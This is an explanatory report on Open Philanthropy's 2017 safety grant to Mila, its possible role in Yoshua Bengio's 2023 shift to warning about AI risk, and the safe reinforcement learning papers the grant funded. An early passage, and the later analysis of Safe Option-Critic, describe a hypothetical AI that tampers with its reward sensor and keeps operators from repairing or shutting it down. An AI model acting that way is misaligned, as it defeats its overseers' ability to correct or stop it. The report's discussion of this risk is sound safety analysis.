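# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Mila and Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI risk

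## Who were the funder and the scientist, and what is the question about them?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation, gave $2.4 million over four years to Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, for research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Two thirds of the money went to the group of Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio. At the time Bengio considered an AI catastrophe a remote possibility. In 2023 he began to warn of it publicly, and he has since moved his own research to the problem. The open question is whether the grant contributed to that change, and if so how much.

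### Yoshua Bengio and Mila

Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks. These are programs made of many layers of simple connected units, and they learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Deep learning was unfashionable for much of Bengio's career. David Krueger, who came to Montreal to study under him in 2013, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that even in 2012 only a handful of research groups worked on it.

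According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Bengio laid the foundations of today's language models in 2003, when he showed that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They won it for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). LeCun had by then joined Facebook, and Hinton spent years at Google, but Bengio stayed in academia. His website lists him as the most-cited living scientist in any field.

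Mila grew out of a laboratory that Bengio founded in 1993. According to Mila, it expanded into a joint venture with McGill University in 2017 and became a nonprofit in 2018. In 2017 it was still called MILA, an acronym for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms.

Bengio changed his position between the winter and summer of 2023, a change this report calls "the 2023 turn". He signed an open letter of March 29 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports. He and Hinton also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, by now a professor at Mila, has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement. According to LawZero's biography,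 *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio decided in 2023 to spend the rest of his career on reducing catastrophic risks from AI and developing the technology for the benefit of all. LawZero, the nonprofit he set up for that purpose, announced its launch in June 2025 (LawZero 2025).

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Tuna and Moskovitz supplied the money. Open Philanthropy became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), at almost the same time as the Mila grant. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has helped the couple give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also backs LawZero, according to *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026).

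The Mila grant was small by the foundation's standards. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the foundation's 2017 grants at well over $100 million, not counting about $90 million more for charities that GiveWell recommended. The whole four-year award to Mila was therefore less than 2.5 percent of the foundation's giving that year.

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria: how much is at stake, how little others are doing, and whether money can make a difference. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led the foundation, argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI did well on all three. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but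 he thought the possible harm was so large that even a modest chance of it justified work in advance, which few people were doing.

His main doubt was about the third criterion, since research on a technology that might be a century away "could easily be futile". He was reassured that some technical problems already seemed possible to work on, and that philanthropy is well placed to support a young field through its slow early years. He also believed that the AI field gave its leading researchers little incentive to take leading roles in thinking about the risks. He wanted them to do so, and a grant to Bengio closely fitted that aim.

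### What the terms mean

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Karnofsky gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the system plays a video game and the reward is the score, it learns to play well. But a far more capable system acting in the real world could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would correctly solve the problem as the designers wrote it down, but it wouldn't be what they wanted. Tests might not reveal the danger, because the system might behave this way only once it was sophisticated enough to carry it out. Safety researchers look for designs that avoid such outcomes.

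Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Karnofsky described two main ways AI could cause such harm. People might misuse a very powerful system, for instance to seize power or commit terrorism, or a system might cause an accident. He put less weight on job losses and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and do less extreme damage.

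The most serious kind of accident is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The system with the tampered sensor would be an example if it kept its operators away from the switch.

A timeline is a person's estimate of how long it will be until human-level AI exists, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Timelines matter here because two researchers can agree that such a system would be dangerous and still disagree about whether to do anything now. Bengio shortened his own timeline in 2023. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, but by that August he gave it 5 to 20 years with 90 percent confidence (Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*).

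### How small the field was in 2017

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organizations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines spent about $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. The largest technical group, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI perhaps one. These figures are rough and leave out mainstream computer science that might have proved relevant. Even so, the Mila grant, at $600,000 a year, equaled nearly 6 percent of the field's forecast spending for 2017. The forecast did not include the grant. AI Impacts mentioned a "forthcoming center" under Bengio in February 2017 but had no budget for it.

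These numbers were tiny compared with machine learning as a whole. In an online forum discussion, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, one participant reported a September 2018 count of 37 safety researchers, excluding those at MIRI. Another guessed that 10,000 people were working to advance AI, but warned that the guess could be off by a factor of ten. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that by 2025 the safety field had grown to the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research.

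The subject also had a poor reputation. Krueger told the parliamentary committee that human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Karnofsky's impression in 2016 was milder. His foundation had sought out 35 AI researchers, especially skeptics, and spoken to 25 of them. Most had given the matter little time but seemed broadly sympathetic to the foundation's plans. The sample probably makes the field look more sympathetic than it was, since a few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of strong skepticism declined to talk. Researchers may also have been more polite to a foundation with money to give than they would have been to a graduate student.

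Attitudes were beginning to shift by the time of the grant. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced a set of principles for AI. The principles referred openly to superintelligence and existential risk, and many leading researchers are on record as having signed them. *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) calls the conference a milestone in bringing the subject into the mainstream, though this is the organizer's own assessment.

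### Two hypotheses and three claims

The first hypothesis is that the grant drew Bengio towards AI safety and so helped to bring about the 2023 turn. On this view, the money gave his students a reason to work on the subject and put his group in regular contact with people who took catastrophic risk seriously. When ChatGPT appeared, he already knew the arguments and had some of the right people around him. But Bengio's interest may have come before the money. In a 2017 online discussion of the award, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, commenters credited the Future of Life Institute's conference and Krueger with sparking it. For the hypothesis to hold, the grant must have added something to what they had already done.

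The rival hypothesis is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused Bengio's turn, and that it would have happened without the grant. The two systems were much better than he had expected, so he drastically shortened his timeline, and a danger he had thought was distant became urgent. His own account supports this explanation.

Both hypotheses can be partly true, because they concern different beliefs. Contact with safety researchers could teach Bengio why a very capable system might be dangerous. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to believe that such a system was near, which contact with those researchers was less likely to do.

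Choosing between them means estimating a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe the world without the grant, so the estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as Bengio's statements before and after, or the paths of similar researchers. It also depends on what one assumes would have happened instead. Open Philanthropy noted in its announcement, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), that Mila was already fairly well funded. Bengio might have found other money for a student or two to work on safety, or he might have left the subject alone.

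Three claims about the grant are easy to confuse.

The claim that the grant caused Bengio's turn to AI risk means that he would not have turned without it. Anyone who makes this claim needs a reason to think that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would not have changed his mind if Open Philanthropy had never paid for safety research at Mila.

**The grant made the turn earlier or likelier.** This is a much weaker claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bengio had an 80 percent chance of turning by the end of 2023 without the grant and an 85 percent chance with it. The grant then had a real effect of five percentage points. But given that he did turn, the chance that he would not have done so by then without the grant is only 5 in 85, or about 6 percent, assuming the grant could not have put him off. Similarly, if he would otherwise have turned in 2024, we can credit the grant with one additional year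 of his work and influence, but with little of what he has done since.

**The grant made him more effective once he had turned to AI risk.** This could be true even if the grant did not change his opinions. Bengio was 59 when he took up the new field, and it would have helped him to have students and colleagues who already knew its literature. Evidence for this would be people and ideas from the grant years that carried over into his later work.

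The grant could have helped Bengio's work on AI risk without causing his turn to it, so evidence for one claim may not support the other. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 were enough to change his mind, the grant did not cause the turn, but it may still have made him better at the work that followed. For example, a student the grant supported might have become indispensable to him after 2023 without having helped change his mind.

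### Chronology

Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* dates the award to May 2017, and Open Philanthropy's own announcement to July.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Krueger arrives in Montreal to study deep learning | *Diary of a Doomer* |
| 2017 | The Future of Life Institute holds its Asilomar conference | Future of Life Institute |
| May or July 2017 | Open Philanthropy awards $2.4 million to Mila | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |
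| 2019 | Bengio, Hinton and LeCun receive the 2018 Turing Award | ACM SIGAI |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell publishes *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of AI | Bengio |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | TIME |
| March 29, 2023 | Date of the open letter, with Bengio's signature, asking for a six-month halt | Mila |
| 2023 | Bengio and Hinton sign the statement on extinction risk | Krueger |
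| June 3, 2025 | Bengio launches LawZero | LawZero |
| November 18, 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
| January 15, 2026 | LawZero announces its board and advisory council | Goldman |

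## What did the 2017 grant pay for, and what was it meant to achieve?

The 2017 grant supported safety research at two Montreal universities. Open Philanthropy awarded $400,000 a year for four years ($1.6 million in total) to Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal, and $200,000 a year ($800,000 in total) to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, computer science professors at McGill University who were associate members of Mila.

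The professors named these amounts themselves. Bengio told the foundation that $400,000 was the most additional money he could use productively on AI safety in a year, and the foundation gave him the full amount. Pineau and Precup estimated their figure in the same way. The amount of safety work the professors thought they could do limited the size of the grant, and the foundation might well have paid for more.

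Good Ventures dates the award to May 2017 and Open Philanthropy dates it to July, probably for administrative reasons. Karnofsky noted that the foundation often took months to finalize and announce a grant after recommending it. Vipul Naik, who keeps a public database of donations, dates the announcement to July 19.

Open Philanthropy did not say how many people the money would support. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that academic grants often cover part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. In a similar grant that year, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University about $1.34 million over four years for Percy Liang and three graduate students. In another, the University of California, Berkeley received $1.45 million over four years for four students and about a fifth of the time of two professors, according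 to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. Those grants cost roughly $90,000 to $110,000 a year per student, including the professors' time. At the same rates, $400,000 a year would have paid for about four students in Montreal, or more if students cost less there. Bengio was supervising 25 students and five postdoctoral researchers in late 2016, according to VentureBeat, so the grant could have supported safety work by a noticeable minority of his group.

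### What the foundation wanted

Open Philanthropy said two of its main aims in AI at the time were more high-quality technical research on safety and more people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI well.

Dewey explained why the foundation's second aim was to build the field. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if transformative AI arrived after a professional field had existed for some time, with capable members who criticized one another's work, than if it arrived early and by surprise, when few people had spent their careers thinking about it. He believed that machine learning departments already had people with the right skills but lacked professors who could host students on these problems, students who wanted to work on them, and workshops where they could meet.

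He also named two research priorities. One was reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by interacting with them, because most of what people care about is hard to write as a measurable goal. The other was reliability, or making sure that a system trained in a limited range of situations does not behave very differently in new ones.

Bengio appealed to Open Philanthropy mainly because of his students. The foundation considered him one of the best-placed people in the field to help students become safety researchers. Its advisers had said that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. Any who took up safety there would take the subject with them when they left. The foundation also expected Bengio to be a valuable member of the safety community and to encourage his laboratory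 to take part in it.

### Freedom over topics and the test for renewal

Bengio had presented several possible research directions, which Open Philanthropy did not name in its announcement, but he could spend the money on whatever safety projects came to seem most promising. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its technical advisers and other grantees. The Berkeley grant started with a more definite plan, to study how badly specified goals produce undesirable behavior in robots, though its professors could change course too.

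Some of the technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's plan. The foundation thought parts of it were very likely to be valuable and had doubts about others. It was not especially worried, because researchers in such a new field were bound to disagree about what to study. It said it would probably consider the grant worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed.

The foundation's staff planned to spend several days in Montreal in the first few months, talk with Bengio about his projects and results after six months, and then repeat the conversation every year. They would publish notes "if the conversation warrants it".

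In 2020 the foundation would decide whether to renew the grant. It expected to do so if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio better understood each other's views on why the work was valuable. It would probably not renew if he was spending half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. This test was lenient, because Bengio could spend a good deal of the grant on such work and still have a chance of renewal.

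### Did the foundation set out to persuade Bengio?

Open Philanthropy did not list changing Bengio's mind among the grant's aims. It had found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own, and it described him as excited to take part in its funding of the subject, so some of his interest predated the grant.

The extent of the agreement is less clear. The foundation was explaining why it had chosen Bengio, and Mila's staff reviewed the text before publication, so neither side had much reason to dwell on differences. The foundation also didn't say what the two perspectives had in common. Bengio could have agreed that safety problems deserved study while still regarding a catastrophe as remote. The hope for a better mutual understanding by 2020 also suggests that the two sides did not yet fully understand each other, at least on the research agenda.

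The foundation hoped to influence how its academic grantees thought. Dewey described taking a "personal, hands-on approach" because the problems that most interested the foundation were a little unusual and difficult to explain. He called the awards "relationship-based grants" and expected to spend a lot of time talking with professors and students about which projects to pursue. The foundation had already held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees, where it asked them to give talks on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators intend. Dewey was pleased with how quickly they took up the subject.

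This was a kind of persuasion, though mostly about which problems to study. It could have affected Bengio's view of why advanced AI might be dangerous. Dewey did not describe any effort to convince professors that advanced AI would arrive soon, though he and Karnofsky both took that possibility seriously.

Some of the contact also took place before the award, when staff met Bengio and several of his students during the foundation's outreach to machine learning researchers. Those meetings helped convince the foundation to fund him. If they changed his thinking, some credit goes to the foundation but none to the grant, because the meetings would have happened even if the foundation had decided not to fund him.

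On the first hypothesis, a change in Bengio's beliefs about catastrophic risk would have been a by-product of a program with other goals. This doesn't make such a change unlikely, but it does mean that the foundation had no plan to look for it. Dewey proposed to judge the strategy by the growth of the field, which can be counted, and Bengio's opinions mattered for renewal only where they concerned his research.

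### How much could the money add?

Open Philanthropy thought Mila had a "somewhat limited" ability to use more money because it was already fairly well funded. Other awards from 2016 and 2017 support this judgment.

In November 2016 Google announced an award of 4.5 million Canadian dollars ($3.375 million) over three years to Bengio and seven colleagues, including Pineau and Precup. Bengio told VentureBeat that it was the largest they had received from a private company. Google, IBM, Samsung and Intel had all given him money before. The new award was worth $1.125 million a year, nearly twice the $600,000 a year from Open Philanthropy, but eight people shared it. Assuming they split it equally, each received about $140,000 a year. By that standard, $400,000 a year for Bengio and his co-investigators was substantial.

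Two months later Microsoft promised $7 million over five years, of which $6 million was for the Université de Montréal, as Mila reported.

Government funding was far larger than the 2017 grant. In September 2016 a Canadian federal fund awarded 93.5 million Canadian dollars to a project on deep learning and data science that Bengio was to lead, according to Polytechnique Montréal. At the exchange rate Google used, this was about $70 million, or 29 times the 2017 grant, although three institutions shared it. The 2017 federal budget provided 125 million Canadian dollars for a national AI strategy, and the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists Mila as one of its three institutes. Quebec set aside another 100 million for AI in Montreal, according to *University Affairs*.

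Bengio's institute had so much money available that he could probably have found support for a few students to work on safety without Open Philanthropy. He also had little to gain personally. He had chosen to stay independent of Google, and he told VentureBeat that his salary was very good and that he didn't "need to get the millions".

The other funders had their own purposes, however. Google was interested in natural language understanding, among other things, and the federal government wanted Canadian jobs and products in return for its money. Open Philanthropy's money was for safety research. A restricted grant can change what a rich laboratory works on even if it hardly changes the budget, because the laboratory has to find someone to do the work. Bengio's figure of $400,000 also suggests that he saw more safety research worth doing than he was then paying for.

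This argument depends on the grant having led people to do something new. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had contributed $1.186 million to a round of safety grants run by the Future of Life Institute. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reviewed the results and reported that Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. The Mila grant could have had the same problem, because Bengio could choose his topics, much ordinary machine learning research has some bearing on reliability, and a group with several sources of money can easily move an existing project from one source to another.

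A third of the grant went to two McGill professors, Pineau and Precup, who had just taken on demanding jobs in industry and may have lacked time more than money. By the end of 2017, Pineau was leading a new Facebook laboratory in Montreal, and Precup was dividing her time between McGill and Google DeepMind's new Montreal office, which she headed. Precup told University Affairs that she was spending less time at the university, though she still advised graduate students.

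### What the foundation reported afterwards

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published notes of any of its conversations with Bengio, or a later assessment of the grant. It had promised notes only where a conversation warranted them, so their absence does not show that the conversations went badly or never took place. But without notes or an assessment, outsiders do not know what Open Philanthropy thought the money achieved.

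The review of the Future of Life Institute grants suggests what such an assessment might have contained. Staff worked out that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when the foundation decided to contribute. Six of those seemed to have gone fairly well. Staff also judged that the foundation's money had probably done little to increase the program's wider benefits, such as making safety research more respectable, because the institute would have gone ahead without it. To assess the Mila grant in the same way, staff would have had to ask which safety projects would not have existed without it.

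The foundation may have asked this privately. Karnofsky reported that it completed an internal review of its AI grants in 2017 and might publish a summary. In the same post he named three of the year's grants for technical safety research, to MIRI, Berkeley and Liang's laboratory at Stanford. He left out Mila without giving a reason, although its grant was larger than either of the university grants he named. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the foundation took credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. Its main example of a successful early grant was $250,000 in 2019 for what became MATS, a training program for safety researchers.

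Open Philanthropy's decision on renewal is hard to interpret as a judgment of the 2017 grant. The foundation lists only one other grant to Mila under the institute's old name, $237,931 for a project on AI consciousness. Naik dates this grant to 2021 and takes it as a sign that the foundation was still satisfied, but it is weak evidence because it was a tenth the size of the 2017 grant and on a different subject. At Stanford, by contrast, the foundation followed its 2017 grant with $1.5 million in November 2021 for more of Liang's safety research, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University*. Open Philanthropy later gave Mila $2 million for safety research, but did not describe it as a renewal.

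By its own criteria, the foundation would probably have renewed the grant if the research had gone well and the two sides had come to understand each other better. The lack of a renewal therefore suggests that it was disappointed on at least one of these points. But the evidence is weak, because Bengio may not have asked for more money, and Mila had plenty from other sources. The four-year grant was due to end by mid-2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it contributed to Bengio's turn to AI risk in 2023, it did so through ideas and people that remained after the funding ended.

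## What research can be traced to the grant?

At least two research papers came out of the 2017 grant. Both appeared in 2018, and Doina Precup of McGill co-wrote them. No paper by Bengio is known to credit the grant, although two thirds of the money went to his group.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Mila appears to have published a list of what the grant produced, so the evidence comes from the funding acknowledgements in papers, where researchers name who paid for the work.

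### What an acknowledgement can show

A funding acknowledgement is good evidence that a funder's money reached the researchers, who have little reason to thank a foundation that did not fund them. It does not show how much they received or whether they would have written the same paper without the money, and it may not identify the grant. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021), a paper from outside Mila, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the two McGill papers name only the foundation. Their money almost certainly came from the 2017 grant, since Precup was a named recipient and the papers came out the following year.

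A missing acknowledgement is much weaker evidence. Researchers at Mila often had many funders at once. The funding statement in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), a Mila paper on inputs designed to fool neural networks, lists awards from six funders and credits Facebook with providing computing, but does not list Open Philanthropy. When one funder pays a student's stipend, another pays for equipment and a third supports the professor, researchers can easily leave one out. Grants also pay for reading, discussion and failed projects, which often don't lead to a paper.

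### Safe Option-Critic

The clearest case is *Safe Option-Critic* (2018), by the McGill students Jain and Khetarpal and their professor, Precup. They thank Open Philanthropy "for funding this work" and present the paper as a contribution to AI safety, citing the Asilomar principles. They define safety as preventing undesirable behavior, in particular by reducing visits to undesirable states while a system learns.

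Their method is a form of reinforcement learning. At each step the system, called an agent, observes its state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting slightly less. To do this, it learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the return that will follow.

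After each step the agent can check its estimate against what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.99 in most of these experiments. If the agent estimated a return of 10, then received a reward of 2 and arrived in a state it values at 9, the error without discounting is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, and the agent raises its original estimate a little.

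An option is a reusable behavior that lasts for several steps. It has a set of states where it can begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In Jain and Khetarpal's example of cooking, the options might be going to the market, buying vegetables and making the dish, while the basic actions would be muscle twitches. Precup and two colleagues had already developed the option-critic, which learns options from experience so that programmers don't have to specify them.

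Jain and colleagues added a penalty for unpredictability. An ordinary agent maximizes its expected return. Theirs maximizes

Q(s₀, ω₀) − ψ E[δ²]

where s₀ is the starting state, ω₀ is the option chosen there, and E[δ²] is the average squared error of the actions the option might take first. The weight ψ (psi) sets how much the agent cares about predictability. At zero the method is the ordinary option-critic.

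Squaring the error makes large surprises count heavily, whether good or bad. Once the agent has learned accurate values, its errors average zero, so the average squared error is their variance. This variance comes from randomness that more learning can't remove. In training, the penalty makes a first action less likely in proportion to the squared error it produced. The penalty doesn't affect when options end.

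### What the tests found

The first test was a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a reward of 50 for reaching a goal. Ordinary squares gave no reward, while a patch of "frozen" squares gave random rewards between −15 and 15. Those rewards also average zero, so an agent that maximizes only its average return has no reason to avoid the frozen squares. But their variance is 75, which amounts to a penalty of 3.75 at ψ = 0.05, the weight that worked best.

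The penalty changed the route. In tests after training, the ordinary agent used both hallways about equally, while the safe agent favored the one that avoided the ice. The safe agent's returns also varied less over 200 repetitions of the experiment. This clearly shows that the method works as intended in a simple case. However, the visit counts come from agents that had already been trained, whereas the definition of safety concerned behavior during learning.

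The next test was CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns one point per step. Over 50 repetitions, agents with ψ = 0.25 learned faster than agents without the penalty, and their returns varied less. Safety helped performance in this task, since an agent that avoids erratic situations is also less likely to drop the pole.

The hardest tests used three Atari video games. The table gives the average score over 100 games after training, with the standard deviation between games in brackets.

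| Weight ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

At the best weight for each game, the penalty raised the average score by 19 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, 22 percent in Amidar and 4.5 percent in Q\*bert. The gains in Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar are four to six times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in the 100 test games. The gain in Q\*bert is about the size of its standard error and could easily be luck.

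Even the larger gains need some caution. The standard deviations measure how much a trained agent's score varied from game to game. They don't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the agent, and retraining can change results a lot in reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of several weights after seeing the scores also makes the method look better than it is.

The penalty was meant to reduce variability, but its effect was mixed. At the best weights, the standard deviation fell by almost half in Q\*bert and by a fifth in Ms. Pac-Man, but rose slightly in Amidar. The method also did not always beat simpler ones. In Q\*bert, an earlier algorithm without options had scored higher, at 21,308.

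The penalty's effect also depended heavily on its weight, ψ. In Q\*bert, raising ψ from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the score by more than 90 percent, and at 0.25 the agent scored 298. An agent that avoids every surprise stops exploring and never learns to play well. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the same weight left the score almost unchanged from the score without a penalty. A designer therefore has to try several weights to find a suitable one for each task, which is easy in a video game but much harder in a setting where one bad choice could do serious damage.

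### Does avoiding variance help prevent a catastrophe?

One can reasonably argue that it does. An ordinary agent is indifferent between a safe route and a gamble with the same average result, and most people would not want a powerful AI system to be indifferent in that way. A system that avoided situations it could not predict might also stay closer to conditions its designers had tested.

However, the method needs experience to work. The agent learns that ice is unpredictable by walking on it many times. If an action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, an agent that has taken it a thousand times has probably seen nothing unusual, and its squared error will stay small until a disaster happens.

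The penalty also assumes that the reward correctly describes what people want. The system in Karnofsky's example tampers with the sensor that reports its reward. Once it controls the sensor, it receives the same high reward at every step. Its temporal-difference error is then close to zero, so the penalty does nothing to discourage the tampering, because the system can predict the outcome perfectly even when people lose control of it. The penalty might even make tampering more attractive, since the rewards from doing the intended task are less predictable.

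The paper therefore contributes to making ordinary reinforcement learning more cautious, but it is only loosely connected to the catastrophic risks that led Open Philanthropy to fund the field.

Precup might also have pursued the idea without the grant, since *Safe Option-Critic* joined two lines of research already under way in Precup's group. Precup's doctoral thesis in 2000 was about options. Precup had also co-written a paper on risk in exploration as early as 2005, and Jain and colleagues took their measure of predictability from a 2013 paper by Clement Gehring and Precup. Open Philanthropy worried about a similar pattern when it reviewed the Future of Life Institute's grants, although the Mila grant may well have allowed two students to take up the subject sooner or spend more time on it.

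### Learning safe policies with expert guidance

The other funded paper, *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018), addresses the possibility that the designer has written down the wrong reward. It assumes that the agent does not know the true reward but can observe an expert who does the task nearly as well as possible. Many reward functions could explain the expert's behavior, so the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all of them.

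One example has two routes and two possible reward functions. The top route, which the expert takes, earns 100 under one function and 70 under the other. The bottom route earns 90 under both. An agent that tries to match the expert under every possible reward takes the top route. The cautious agent takes the bottom route because the top one might earn only 70.

Stated formally, the agent solves

max over μ, min over w, of w · μ

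where μ describes how often a policy meets each feature of the environment, such as a type of terrain, and w gives the reward attached to each feature. The agent chooses μ, and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst w that is consistent with the expert. Huang and colleagues proved that a computer can solve this problem exactly in a reasonable time if it can solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems in a reasonable time. They also gave a faster approximate method, in which the agent and the adversary play many rounds and respond to each other's past choices. The guaranteed gap from the best answer shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many.

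In their main experiment, an expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a much larger grid that also contained a fifth type, which it avoided completely. The expert's behavior gave no information about the fifth type, so the worst reward consistent with the evidence made that terrain very harmful. In a version of CartPole with two unexplained blocks beside the track, the agent at first avoided both. After also learning from a second expert who crossed one of the blocks safely, it moved over that block too.

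This is closer to Karnofsky's and Dewey's concerns, because the agent treats its knowledge of the reward as incomplete. Unlike an agent that learns from its own errors, it can also avoid a danger without first experiencing it. But the designer still has to supply the right list of features. If nobody had told the agent that the fifth terrain differed from the other four, it would have had no reason to go around it. In a complex environment, an agent might also meet so many new things that it could do very little.

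The preprint has no acknowledgements, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Jessie Huang and Precup thank Open Philanthropy and NSERC, Canada's federal research council for science and engineering. The other two researchers, Fa Wu and Yang Cai, credit only public grants. Readers of the preprint alone would have missed the connection with Open Philanthropy, and the same could be true of other papers from the period.

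### Two later McGill papers

McGill researchers wrote at least two more papers on related subjects before the grant was due to end in mid-2021. Neither names Open Philanthropy.

Jain returned to variance in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021). *Safe Option-Critic* had penalized unpredictability only at the start and had suggested extending the penalty to everything the agent does afterwards. The new method did this for agents without options. It learned a running estimate of the variance of the whole return and subtracted a multiple of it from the objective.

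In another four-room grid, the new agent again avoided the unpredictable area with little loss of return. The loss was clearer with simulated robots. Compared with a standard algorithm, the method cut the variance of the score by 93 percent for one robot, 39 percent for another and 24 percent for the third, but it also lowered their average scores by 12 to 16 percent. These results did not support the hope, raised by the Atari results, that an agent could become both safer and better at its task.

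The acknowledgements in this paper list colleagues and reviewers but no funder. Somebody must have paid for the work, so we can infer little from the omission about who did, and it could have been Open Philanthropy.

The other paper is more likely to be independent of the grant. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) names no funder except NSERC. Satija did part of the work as an intern at Facebook, where Pineau also worked.

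They studied agents that must keep a total cost, such as damage, below a fixed limit while they pursue a reward. This is difficult because the limit applies to a whole attempt, but the agent must decide one step at a time. Their method estimates, in every state, the cost the agent has probably incurred so far and the cost it can expect from there on. The agent then chooses only actions that keep the sum of the two within the limit. They proved that if a policy meets the limit and each update is small enough, the next policy will meet it too.

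In a grid with dangerous pits, the limit allowed an agent to cross two pits on average. The new method kept agents within this limit better than a leading alternative did, though they earned somewhat less reward. In tests with simulated robots, it also kept agents within the limit for most of the training. In one of those tests, however, some agents got stuck in unsafe behavior and never recovered. Some agents also broke the limit early in training, because all of them began by acting randomly. Satija and colleagues concluded that no agent can be completely safe without some prior knowledge, and that an agent has to acquire this knowledge by exploring if nobody supplies it. This is a serious obstacle to preventing catastrophes by trial and error.

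The grant may have supported Pineau without being acknowledged. But a funder's omission is more informative when researchers name another funder than when they name none.

### The missing papers from Bengio's share

Much less evidence ties research to Bengio's $1.6 million. Several papers from Montreal fit the grant's purpose, but none of them links the work to the grant.

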